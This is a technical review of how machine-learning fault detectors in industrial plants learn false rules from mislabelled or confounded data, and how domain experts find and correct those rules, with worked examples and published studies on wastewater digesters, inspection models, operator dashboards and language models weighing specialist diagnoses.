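Correcting the labels can therefore change a model's measured accuracy without changing the model. *Superconducting radio-frequency cavity fault classification using machine learning at Jefferson Laboratory* (2020) reports that new labels raised the measured accuracy of a particle accelerator's fault-type model from 78.2% to 82.4%, removing about a fifth of its apparent errors. Such gains can be misleading if experts re-examine only the cases where the model and the label disagree, because agreement then cannot fall.

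### An example with a bypass period

When real faults are rare, even a low rate of labeling errors can make most of the fault labels wrong. Suppose a log contains 10,000 normal records and 50 records of real faults, and someone mislabels 1% of the normal records as faults. This adds 100 false fault labels to the 50 true ones, so two thirds of the fault labels are wrong.

The effect of labeling errors on the model depends on where they fall. Suppose the plant ran normally with a bypass open for 120 of the records. If the errors fall at random, about one of them lands in this period, so the rule "if the bypass is open, then there is a fault" has a confidence of about 1%. But if all 100 errors fall in this period, perhaps because a technician saw odd flow readings and marked most of it as a fault, the rule's confidence is 100/120, or 83%, and the model learns that an open bypass means a fault.

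Testing the model on records with the same errors favours the false rule. The table compares two simple detectors on the whole log.

| Detector | Fault labels it matches | Alarms on records labelled normal | Measured F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raises an alarm whenever the bypass is open | 100 of 150 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Raises an alarm on the 50 real faults only | 50 of 150 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first detector has the higher score, even though it finds no real faults and the second finds all of them with no false alarms. An operator who remembers why the bypass was open can explain all 100 errors at once. If the errors had been random, someone would have had to find them one by one.

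### Controllers and maintenance crews

A model can learn a false rule even from correct records if a controller or an operator was adjusting the process. At the top of a distillation column, the vapour condenses and some of the liquid, called reflux, returns to the column, which makes the top product purer. Siang and colleagues recount an example, published by MacGregor and others in 1991, in which high reflux went with low purity in the plant's data because the controller or an operator had raised the reflux whenever purity fell. A model trained on these data would learn that reflux makes the product less pure.

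Simple algebra shows how the sign reverses. Let y be the deviation of purity from its target, u the change in reflux, and d a disturbance such as a change in the feed. The column follows y = gu + d, where g is positive because reflux raises purity. The controller sets u = −ky, so it adds reflux when purity is low. Every record then satisfies y = −u/k, and the model learns a slope of −1/k, which depends on the controller's setting and not on the column. If g is 0.5 and k is 4, one more unit of reflux raises purity by 0.5, but the model learns that it lowers purity by 0.25.

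The controller also masks the effect of the disturbance. Combining the two equations gives y = d/(1 + gk), so in this example the feed affects purity only a third as much as it would without control. With a tighter controller, the feed would appear to have almost no effect on purity.

The learned rule that high reflux indicates low purity holds while the controller keeps its setting, so a soft sensor can rely on it during that time. The rule fails once someone retunes the controller or switches it to manual, and it is always wrong as advice on how to run the column. Siang and colleagues suggest checking the stored mode of each control loop to see which records come from automatic control. If the history is uninformative, engineers can agree with plant staff to change the reflux deliberately and measure the response.

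Some statistical methods try to separate causes from mere associations. Ziletti (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, simulated 1,190 batch plants and tested how well eight methods found the variables that directly affect an outcome such as product quality. In some plants, a controller held one of the causes near its setpoint. In others, simulated operators adjusted a cause after the outcome had gone off target. Neither condition made much difference to the three methods that gave the most precise short lists of causes. However, Ziletti excluded from the possible answers the valve that the controller moves and the disturbance that it cancels, which are two of the variables that a method is most likely to misjudge under control.

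Plain correlation often failed to separate causes from effects. When the causes explained only a small part of the outcome, it ranked a downstream measurement, which responds to the outcome, above every true cause in all ten simulated plants. An operator's corrective action also responds to the outcome, so a model can wrongly identify it as a cause in the same way.

Preventive maintenance can mislead a model over months or years. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*, studied more than 4,000 maintenance contracts for industrial equipment. They point out that machines prone to failure may receive more maintenance. Suppose a fragile machine fails ten times a year with two services and five times with six, while a robust machine fails twice with two services and once with six. A sensible provider gives the fragile machine six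 services and the robust one two. The records show five failures with frequent maintenance and two with infrequent maintenance, so maintenance appears to cause failures, although it halves them for both machines.

Vanderschueren and colleagues correct for this by estimating how often each machine would have failed with more or less maintenance, given its type, age and use. They report that their schedules were more accurate and cheaper than those from an ordinary predictive model. The method assumes that the data include everything that affects both the frequency of maintenance and the number of failures. This assumption fails if, for example, a technician services one pump more often because it sounds rough, and nobody records the sound.

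Timely repairs also remove failures that a model could learn from. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), a review, notes that if a machine deteriorates, receives maintenance and fails later, the time to failure is misleading for readings taken before the maintenance. For example, a crew might replace a badly vibrating bearing on day 40, and the new bearing might fail on day 300. The reading from day 39 is then labeled "261 days to failure", so the model learns that strong vibration is safe. If the new bearing never fails, the record contains no failure at all. The more worn bearings the crew catches, the more misleading examples the model receives.

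### Shortcuts in visual inspection

Inspection models can give right answers for irrelevant reasons. Researchers call this the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff et al., 2020) found it in several kinds of anomaly detector. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024; journal version 2025) measured the harm it could do in product inspection.

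One of their detectors stores images of defect-free products and scores each new image by its distance from the most similar ones, measured as the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. It reached an average F1 of 0.92 on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The researchers traced the scores back to the pixels and to coarse or fine patterns in the image. Much of each score came from the real defect, but a noticeable part came from fine-grained noise in the background.

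To test whether this mattered, they changed the software that shrinks the photographs before inspection. The new method smooths the image and arguably improves its quality, but the share of defective products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and F1 fell to 0.80.

Cleaner images can make the detector worse, as a simplified example shows. Suppose noise adds 50 points to every image's score, a scratch adds 30, and the alarm threshold is 65. Sound parts score 50 and pass, while scratched parts score 80 and trigger an alarm. If smoother images contain only 20 points of noise, scratched parts score 50 and pass. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute, warns in its article *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that less noise can make a detector treat every product as normal.

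PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features computed by a neural network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change. When the images were blurred before inspection, both detectors had an F1 of at least 0.93 with either resizing method, which supports the researchers' explanation. They attribute the problem mainly to how the detectors work rather than to the data, so more photographs of defect-free products would probably not have prevented it.

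Similar shortcuts occur outside image inspection. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes networked sensor systems whose models exploit the noise of particular sensors. Such a rule could fail when a technician replaces a sensor with an identical one. In the inspection case, the only immediate sign of trouble would be fewer alarms after a software update, which staff could easily mistake for better production.

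## How domain experts find a false rule

False rules are easiest to find when they are written as if-then statements, because an expert can compare each one with what they know about the plant. Such a comparison revealed the two bad samples from a wastewater plant.

### Reading the rules of a wastewater digester

In a digester, microorganisms break down organic waste without oxygen and give off biogas. If too much acid builds up, the process can collapse, and recovery is slow. The signs are a pH below 7, a high concentration of volatile fatty acids and a low alkalinity ratio, usually under 0.3. In *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*, Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008) learned rules to detect this condition from 589 samples from a pilot digester of about one cubic metre. An expert had given each sample a score from 0 (healthy) to 1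 (acid).

The rules were fuzzy, which means that a condition such as "the pH is high" can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. If a sample meets the conditions of rule q to degree w_q, and the rule's conclusion is the score θ_q, the model predicts the weighted average

ŷ = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

When a sample meets the conditions of only one rule, w cancels out and the prediction is that rule's conclusion. A rule learned from one such sample therefore reproduces the sample's label almost exactly, so a wrong label does not show up in the training error.

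The program produced 53 rules based on pH, fatty acids, inflow and the methane content of the gas. Rules 5 and 6 predicted acid failure at high pH, with scores of 0.999 and 1, which contradicts the definition of acid failure. The team found that each of these rules was based on a single sample that met no other rule's conditions. One sample had a pH of 8.5. The other had a pH of 7.6 and an alkalinity ratio above 0.8. The check of this second sample relied on the alkalinity ratio, which the rules did not use. The team judged both samples erroneous, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, removed them and learned the rules again. The new set had 51 rules and did not include the two false ones.

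The order of the list helped because it put both false rules in the first six lines. The program first picks the rules that explain most of the variation in the scores. Only 35 of the 589 samples scored above 0.5, so a rule that fits even one of them ranks high. If the program had sorted the rules by support, both false rules would have been at the bottom.

It is less clear how much the correction improved the predictions. The error index rose from 0.046 to 0.056, which the team attributes to another change, reducing the 49 distinct conclusions to six to make the rules easier to read. The team also used all the samples for learning and kept none for testing. Removing the samples could have done harm. If the pH sensor was faulty but the digester really was acid, the team discarded two of its 35 examples of failure when it could have corrected the pH reading in each. This is less likely for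 the second sample, where the alkalinity ratio also contradicted the label.

### Obvious, insightful and misleading rules

In *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) studied the production of ethylene oxide from ethylene and oxygen, a reaction that gives off heat and can produce flammable mixtures. Detailed records of real failures are scarce, so the team simulated each failure 125 times. From these simulations, a program learned rules about how a failure affects the rest of the process and rules for diagnosing the failure from readings taken seconds after it begins.

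The researchers sorted the rules about effects into obvious rules, rules that give insight into the process, and misleading rules. One printed rule links a leak before the compressor to a high concentration of ethylene oxide in the product. An operator might not expect this link, and it matters because the mixture can become flammable at 2.6% ethylene oxide by volume. The paper prints only obvious and insightful rules and doesn't count the misleading ones. It therefore shows that people can sort the rules by reading them, but not how often a learned rule is misleading.

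The diagnostic rules were short, with about three conditions each and one or two rules per failure. Their average AUROC over six failures was 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for five standard methods, so using readable rules did not reduce accuracy here. But one rule looks suspicious. It diagnoses a cooling-water valve stuck closed if the measured temperature is between 165 and 166 °C 20 seconds after the failure. A process engineer would agree that losing cooling water raises the temperature, but would ask why 167 °C would not also indicate a stuck valve. The researchers note that the rules reflect the small number of failures in the training data. A one-degree band may be enough to tell six simulated failures apart, but many other faults could produce the same temperature in a real plant.

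### Ordering a list that is too long to read

A program can mine thousands of rules, as Feng and colleagues' program did from the SWaT data, so someone has to decide which to read first. Kharal (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based Fault Diagnosis and Insight Harvesting*, mined rules from the records of 1,941 faulty steel plates and shortened the list using support, confidence, length and lift. *Lift* is a rule's confidence divided by the share of all records in which its conclusion holds. A lift of 1 means the condition gives no information about the conclusion.

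These measures can mislead if the data have been rebalanced. Some of the seven fault types were rare, so Kharal added artificial records, each a blend of two similar real ones, until every type had 673. One rule then linked dirt on the plate to a narrow range of conveyor lengths and positions on the plate, with 99% confidence and 309 supporting records. Only 55 real plates had this fault, so most of the 309 must be artificial. And because every type now made up one seventh of the data, lift was always seven times the confidence, so ranking the rules by lift gave the same order as ranking them by confidence. An engineer at the mill might know whether that conveyor makes plates dirty or whether the dirty plates just came from one production run.

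Experts can rank the rules by support, conflict with physics or recency. Ranking by support, lowest first, puts the rules that rest on one or two samples at the top. To rank by conflict with physics, an engineer writes down the expected direction of each effect, such as "more reflux, higher purity", and a program lists the rules that go the other way. To rank by recency, the program recalculates each rule's confidence on the latest records and lists the largest falls first. The table applies all three rankings to rules like those in earlier examples, with invented numbers.

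| Learned rule | Support | Confidence in all records | Confidence in the latest 100 that meet the condition | Ranking that brings it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the pH is high, then the digester is turning acid | 1 | 100% | Too few records | Support, physics |
| If the valve opens, then the flow rises within five seconds | 1,100 | 90% | 15% | Recency |
| If the reflux is high, then the purity is low | 5,000 | 95% | 95% | Physics |
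| If the plant is running, then the standby pump is off | 600,000 | 100% | 100% | None |

A rule that conflicts with physics is worth investigating, but the conflict alone doesn't show that the rule is false. The reflux rule, for example, predicts purity correctly until someone changes the controller. The standby pump rule is more worrying because experts would not find it using any of the three rankings.

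A program can also search for rules that a model follows against the evidence. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, selects texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. If the model predicts the suggested label significantly more often for these texts than for a control group without the cue, it probably relies on the cue.

This would work in the earlier bypass example, where a technician had wrongly marked 100 of 120 bypass records as faults. The model raises an alarm on all 20 remaining bypass records and on none of the normal records with the bypass closed. But if the technician had marked all 120, there would be no contradicting records to test. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) avoids this problem by looking for spurious cues in a model's weights. Its tests covered images, text and medical data but no plant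 signals.

### Working back from an alarm or a miss

Operators rarely read lists of rules. They are more likely to notice a false rule when an alarm makes no sense to them. If the detector uses explicit rules, it can show which rule was broken, and the expert can look up when that rule began to fail and what happened to the equipment around that time.

Dates are good evidence only if the expert limits the search to the right equipment. Suppose a plant's crews log 40 jobs a week, spread evenly over day and night. The chance that at least one job falls in the hour before a randomly timed alarm is 1 − e^(−40/168), or about 21%, so a match with any job is weak evidence. If the crews work on the valve in question only once in three months, the chance of a coincidental match is about 0.05%. An expert who knows which jobs could affect the valve can therefore rule out most coincidental matches.

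Experts can also compare an anomaly with earlier ones. At the Boxberg power station in Germany, field operators keep a log book of repairs. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard that finds earlier anomalies similar to the current one. If a clogged mill caused a similar anomaly two weeks ago, it may have done so again. Operators said that this would help most where someone had already investigated the earlier case. The same search could expose a false rule if the log book showed that crews had repeatedly found nothing wrong after similar anomalies. But some evidence is available only on site. One field operator pointed out that people can hear the strange noise of a failing engine only when they are beside it.

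Missed failures are harder to diagnose than false alarms because there is no alarm to trace back to a rule. After removing the two bad samples, Destercke and colleagues found five samples of developing acid failure that the model scored too low to trigger an alarm. They looked up the rules these samples had activated and found that about a hundred healthy samples had activated each one too. The healthy samples keep each rule's conclusion close to zero, so the model's prediction for the few failures is also close to zero. The team passed the five samples to experts and warned that it may be difficult to draw conclusions from so few. The labels could be wrong, or the four inputs might not distinguish these failures from healthy operation. If the inputs are the problem, editing the rules would not help, and the expert would have to suggest another measurement.

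### Feature attribution and heat maps

A neural network has no list of rules to read. *Feature attribution* methods instead score each input's contribution to a prediction. For images, the result is usually a *heat map*, which colours each pixel by its score.

The numbers used to explain a prediction can be contributions or effects. Suppose a model predicts impurity as 2a + 5b, where a and b are the deviations of two temperatures from normal. When an alarm sounds, a is 3 and b is 0. The inputs' contributions to the prediction are 6 and 0, so a caused the alarm. Their effects, meaning the change in the prediction per degree, are 2 and 5, so the model is more sensitive to b. An operator deciding where to send a technician needs the contributions, while an engineer who suspects that the model has learned a relation with the wrong sign needs the effects.

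Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, tested several explanation methods on a simulated electric arc furnace, which melts steel. Because they had the simulator's equations, they could calculate how much each input, such as the oxygen rate or arc power, affected the steel's carbon content. They trained models on about 10,000 simulated batches and scored how closely each explanation matched the true effects. A perfect match scored 1, and explanations made from random data scored about 0.55.

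SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that calculate contributions, did not recover the true effects. Methods that average the model's sensitivity over similar batches did well when the model was accurate. The researchers acknowledge that their score favours methods that measure effects, so the result for SHAP and LIME partly follows from how the score is defined. It is still a useful warning, because an engineer could easily take a large SHAP value to mean that turning up that input will raise the carbon content.

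The study compares explanations with how the furnace actually behaves, but someone looking for a false rule needs an explanation that accurately shows what the model has learned. If the model has learned that oxygen raises the carbon content when it really lowers it, a good explanation should show oxygen raising it. The expert will then notice the conflict with chemistry but can't tell from the explanation alone whether the model or the explanation method is wrong. Running the model again with slightly more oxygen and the other inputs unchanged would show whether the model has learned the false rule.

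Heat maps can also look right when the model is partly wrong. In the product inspection study described earlier, a quality engineer would probably have approved the ordinary heat maps. To trace the background noise, Kauffmann and colleagues had to convert each image into coarse and fine patterns and back again. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets the attribution method score each pattern. An inspector would not think to ask for this analysis, even with expert knowledge of scratches.

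If someone has already outlined the defects in a set of test images, a program can compare the outlines with the heat maps and pass only the mismatches to an expert. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) used such a comparison to measure the Clever Hans effect and found it in every detector in at least some cases.

### What power plant operators made of explanations

Dix and colleagues built their dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg, using ten years of recordings from the unit. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs the sensor readings, and its reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. A ring chart shows each sensor's share of the error. An operator can select a sensor to see its actual trend beside the trend the network reconstructed as normal. The screen also lists the alarms that occurred during the anomaly.

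In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators, whose experience ranged from a few months to 40 years, for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave the ring chart the highest rating because it shows them where to send a field operator. They also rated the comparison of actual and normal trends highly, since operators have to look up a signal's limits by hand in the existing control system. The researchers had doubted that the list of alarms would add anything, because operators can already see every alarm, but the operators valued having the relevant ones in one place.

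The trend comparison is probably the best part of the dashboard for finding false rules, though the study didn't examine this. It shows the network's expected values in units the operator uses every day. If a crew has fitted a slower valve, the "normal" line will still rise at the old speed, and an operator who knows about the valve can see at once that the line is out of date. The ring chart would only show that the flow reading was unusual.

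These ratings measure whether operators found the explanations helpful, not whether they could tell false alarms from real ones. Only five people took part, and they saw recorded data, not a live system. A controlled experiment showed a large difference between liking an explanation and finding an error with it.

### False rules that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately trained image models with spurious rules. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They then checked that the model relied on the tag by adding it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the pre-puberty group, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved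 for every signal and group they tested.

When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from the spurious model highlighted it fairly well. But heat maps from sound models often highlighted it too, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model uses it. A blurred background, which has no clear edges, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

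| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named in advance, such as "hospital tag". Explanations made people somewhat less confident in the spurious model but mostly did not reveal what was wrong with it.

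Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the explanations contain the information but people cannot see it. They trained 100 spurious and 100 sound models for each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and noise), then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 72–83% of heat maps and 80–89% of lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the artefact was missing from the image.

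This does not give a plant a ready-made test. The classifier learned from dozens of models that the researchers knew to be spurious or sound, all with the same artefact, whereas a plant usually has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. But the finding does explain part of the disagreement. On the X-rays without a tag, three of the four heat map methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested produced maps that were only weakly similar between spurious and sound models, by the researchers' own scale. A user with only one model can't see this difference because they have no other model's maps to compare.

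An explanation of a single test image also cannot show a cause that appears only in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a model on animal photographs, some of which contained an artificial patch. The model then misclassified an image without the patch, so a heat map of that image could not show the cause. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error to the training images that had influenced it most, and then to the important pixels in those images. The digester team did something similar when it traced two rules to two samples.

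Experts may find false rules more easily in signals than in images. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings to teach a model to associate the coughs with an emotion. Explanations that marked the important moments located the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92. Vibration and flow readings are also signals over time, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to such data. However, the audio researchers knew about the coughs, and their explanation also gave the cough some importance when the model had been trained on clean recordings. They did not test whether an unsuspecting listener would have drawn the right conclusion.

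These experiments suggest that an expert should start with a suspicion and use explanations to check it. People who know the plant have an advantage because they can list likely causes of a false rule, such as last month's bypass, the replaced sensor or the inspector who rejects too much. They can also check a suspicion without an explanation, using the researchers' tag test. To find out whether a model treats an open bypass as a fault, an engineer can take 100 normal records with the bypass closed, change only the bypass signal to "open", and count how many predictions change to "fault". The altered records are artificial, since opening a real bypass would also change the flow, so a positive result is worth checking again on real bypass records. Once the expert has confirmed a false rule, some methods can train the model on a corrected explanation.

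### Language models as readers of diagnostic evidence

Large language models can read sensor summaries, manuals and maintenance logs together, which might help them spot when a diagnostic model is wrong. Kim's *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (October 2026) tested whether they can decide between their own reading of the evidence and a specialist model's diagnosis. The main test used 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, each either normal or with one of five faults. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run first from a numerical summary alone, then with the specialist's diagnosis added. The specialist was a conventional statistical model trained on other runs.

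| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the two separate diagnoses | 92.76% |

The specialist's diagnosis helped the language models, but the plant would have done better to use the specialist alone. Kim asked each language model the same question twice without new information, to separate the specialist's effect from random changes of answer. The main problem was that the language models often failed to use the specialist's correct diagnoses. In 295 cases, the specialist was right and the language model was wrong at first, and the model stayed wrong in 140 of them. In another 99 cases, the specialist was wrong and the language model was right at first, and the model changed its correct answer in only 15.

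Claude Opus 5.5 took none of its 15 chances to correct itself, while Claude Sonnet 5 took 97% of its 58 but kept only a quarter of its correct answers when the specialist was wrong. When the models were told to weigh both sources and defer to neither, they gave up 6 correct answers instead of 15, but missed 161 corrections instead of 140. Also reminding them of their own earlier diagnosis lowered their accuracy to 72.2%. In a test with four of the models, more reasoning effort raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points without the specialist, but by only 2.2 with it.

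The prompts stated that the specialist's diagnosis was not itself physical evidence. Kim had also chosen a specialist that disagreed with the language models often enough for the disagreements to be studied. Both choices could make the shortfall larger than it would be in a plant.

Expert knowledge in the prompt helped in one setting, the diagnosis of bearing damage from vibration recordings. Each type of damage produces peaks at frequencies that depend on the bearing's shape and speed. When Kim supplied these frequencies and explained which damage they indicate, wrong advice overturned correct diagnoses about 25 percentage points less often on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem had no such benefit.

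Kim's results give an idea of how well language models' disagreements with the specialist would guide a search for false rules, although Kim did not ask the models to find any. The specialist was wrong in 99 of the 394 cases where exactly one of the two, the specialist or the language model, was right. An engineer who investigated the specialist after each disagreement in these cases would find a real error about one time in four.

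## Correcting a model through labels and examples

Once an expert has found a false rule, the simplest way to correct it is to label individual cases as normal or faulty, without saying why. Methods that use these labels change anything from the whole model to a single alarm threshold.

### Relabelling, dropping and retraining

A straightforward way to correct a false rule is to fix the training data and retrain the model. An engineer can change a wrong label or drop the record. In the earlier bypass example, relabelling the 100 wrongly marked records gives the model 120 normal examples of an open bypass. Dropping the whole period also removes the false rule, but it leaves no records with the bypass open. An anomaly detector trained on the remaining records would probably raise an alarm the next time someone opened the bypass.

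Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) show in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* that dropping records can backfire. They trained 19 inspection models on photographs of shiny metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in three groups with different colouring. They ran each model on its own training images, all supposedly of good parts, and removed every image that at least six models flagged. The table gives the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for good and defective parts) of three models before and after retraining.

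| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dinomaly | 0.861 to 0.956 | 0.712 to 0.735 | 0.744 to 0.849 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 to 0.798 | 0.500 to 0.764 | 0.820 to 0.723 |
| CFlow | 0.863 to 0.852 | 0.170 to 0.531 | 0.721 to 0.309 |

Each test set had only 10 to 21 defective parts, so a few images can change these scores a lot. Even so, CFlow's collapse in group 3 may mean that the model needed some of the removed images, which nobody had checked, because they showed good parts with an unusual appearance. The researchers intended the list to show experts which images to look at first, and they recommend reviewing images selectively rather than removing every image on it.

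Experts also make mistakes when they review labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can leave wrong labels in place or introduce new ones.

Collecting enough fault labels also takes a lot of work. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector called TAMIS at the French electricity company EDF. Several annotation campaigns there labelled 6,931 daily stretches of data, of which 376 were anomalous, or about one in 18. One set from thermal power production had only 12 anomalies in 578 days. EDF now also collects labels during normal work. A new production unit starts with a generic model trained on other company data. Experts accept or reject the alerts in a daily report, and their decisions are used to train a model suited to that unit. The paper gives no figures for how much this retraining helps.

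Retraining from scratch can also take too long for a system that monitors a running plant, as Alamir and Dion point out. The organisational delay may be even longer. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, say that a correction in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months, because the quality engineers who see the errors must pass them to machine learning engineers, and the plant must then validate the new model.

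### DAICS: retraining part of a network

DAICS, which Abdelaty and colleagues published in 2020, avoids most of this retraining. It monitors actuators and sensors separately.

DAICS keeps a table of the combinations of actuator states that occurred in normal operation. Each row lists the state of every actuator at one moment. A combination that is not in the table triggers an alarm. The SWaT training data produced 146 rows, and the data from the larger WADI testbed produced 2,001.

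DAICS uses a neural network to predict current sensor readings from an earlier minute of data. The network's first layers are shared by all the sensors, and it then splits into output sections that each predict the sensors of one controller. DAICS raises an alarm if a section's error stays above a threshold for 30 seconds. A second, smaller network adjusts the thresholds as the usual level of error changes.

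A correction has four steps:

1. A technician marks an alarm as false and indicates whether it concerns the actuators, one or more groups of sensors, or both.
2. If it concerns the actuators, DAICS adds the current combination of states to the table.
3. If it concerns a group of sensors, DAICS retrains the last three layers of that group's output section, making 100 passes over 32 samples from around the time of the alarm. The rest of the network stays as it was.
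4. The new section replaces the old one. Retraining takes about 0.4 seconds for SWaT and 0.8 seconds for WADI.

The technician needs to understand the plant but not the neural network. However, each actuator correction covers only one combination of actuator states. When SWaT's standby pump P-102 first takes over, the technician can have that combination added to the table. If the pump next starts while a valve elsewhere is in a different position, DAICS raises another alarm because the combination is new. Even if each of the 26 actuators had only two states, there would be about 67 million possible combinations. The technician knows that P-102 may run when the main pump has stopped, but can enter only individual combinations, not the general rule.

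Abdelaty and colleagues ran DAICS on the test days with and without corrections.

| Test data | Corrections | False alarms | F1 | Interventions per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT | Off | 1,251 | 0.777 | None |
| SWaT | On | 645 | 0.889 | 6.6 |
| WADI | Off | 684 | 0.562 | None |
| WADI | On | 226 | 0.804 | 5.3 |

Corrections cut false alarms by about half on SWaT and by two thirds on WADI. But they required 6.6 interventions an hour, or about one every nine minutes, day and night, for a small testbed.

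Suppressing short alarms reduced this burden. On SWaT, a minimum alarm duration of five seconds lowered the rate to 1.96 interventions an hour, and DAICS still detected 33 of the 36 attacks. A 20-second minimum lowered it to 0.95 an hour, but DAICS then detected only 28 attacks. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.889 to 0.877, because short attacks contribute few records. On WADI, a 20-second minimum reduced interventions to 1.95 an hour, but precision, recall and F1 were already lower with a five-second minimum.

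The paper reports no human participants. It assumes a technician who can recognise false alarms, but the tests used recordings, so the dataset's own labels presumably replaced the technician's judgements. The results therefore show what DAICS gains from feedback that is always right. They may also be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest F1, which they must have measured on the test data, since only the test days contain attacks.

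### PatchCore and its memory bank

A model that stores its knowledge as examples can be corrected without retraining. One such model is PatchCore, the inspection model that lost accuracy when researchers changed the image-resizing software. Abbas and colleagues built their correction method on it.

A ready-made image network divides each photograph into 28 × 28 = 784 patches and describes each patch by 1,536 numbers, so that similar patches get similar numbers. From photographs of good products, PatchCore keeps about 1% of the patches, chosen so that every other patch has a stored one reasonably close to it. This store is the *memory bank*. To score a new image, the version that Abbas and colleagues used finds the nine stored patches m₁ to m₉ nearest to each patch p and averages the distances:

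d(p) = (‖p − m₁‖ + ‖p − m₂‖ + … + ‖p − m₉‖) / 9

The score of the image is the largest d(p) among its 784 patches, so one strange patch is enough to cause an alarm.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 6 and a supplier starts printing a harmless mark on a bottle cap. Patches with the mark lie at a distance of 9 from everything in the bank, so the cap scores 9. An inspector answers "normal", and the program adds the cap's patches to the bank. If the mark covers at least nine patches that look alike, the mark on the next cap lies about 1 from nine stored patches, and the alarms stop. If the mark covers only one patch, the average distance to the nine nearest stored patches falls only to (1 + 8 × 9)/9, or 8.1, and the inspector has to dismiss four caps in all before the score drops below 6.

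Most of a dismissed image looks like what the bank already contains, and adding redundant patches can overturn correct decisions. A *novelty gate* therefore admits a patch only if its distance to the nearest stored patch exceeds a limit. The program sets this limit once, before any corrections, to the median of that distance over all patches of the normal images available for review. The gate admits fewer patches when the bank already covers a product well. It admitted an average of 65 of the 784 patches per dismissed alarm for tiles, whose bank was already good, compared with 271 for metal nuts.

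The inspector can also report a missed defect in an image. The program then finds the image patch that is farthest from the bank and deletes the five stored patches nearest to that patch, so similar images should score higher.

### Testing the corrections on other images

A corrected image can't be used for testing because the bank contains its patches. Abbas and colleagues therefore split the test photographs of each product into a review pool (70%) and held-out images (30%). The program made corrections only from the pool and measured AUROC on the held-out images. The researchers used 20 random splits for each of the 15 product categories in MVTec AD, a public collection of inspection photographs.

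The first experiment simulated a new production line by building each bank from ten good images, which left just 78 patches. With up to 90 reviews and the novelty gate on, corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. The corrections closed a median 66% of the gap to a bank built from the full training set. The table shows AUROC on held-out images for seven categories.

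| Category | Ten good images | After corrections | Mean number of reviews | Full training set, uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 12 | 0.826 |
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 42 | 0.900 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 44 | 0.877 |
| Pill | 0.579 | 0.791 | 77 | 0.928 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 80 | 0.940 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 90 | 0.870 |
| Grid | 0.681 | 0.719 | 37 | 0.866 |

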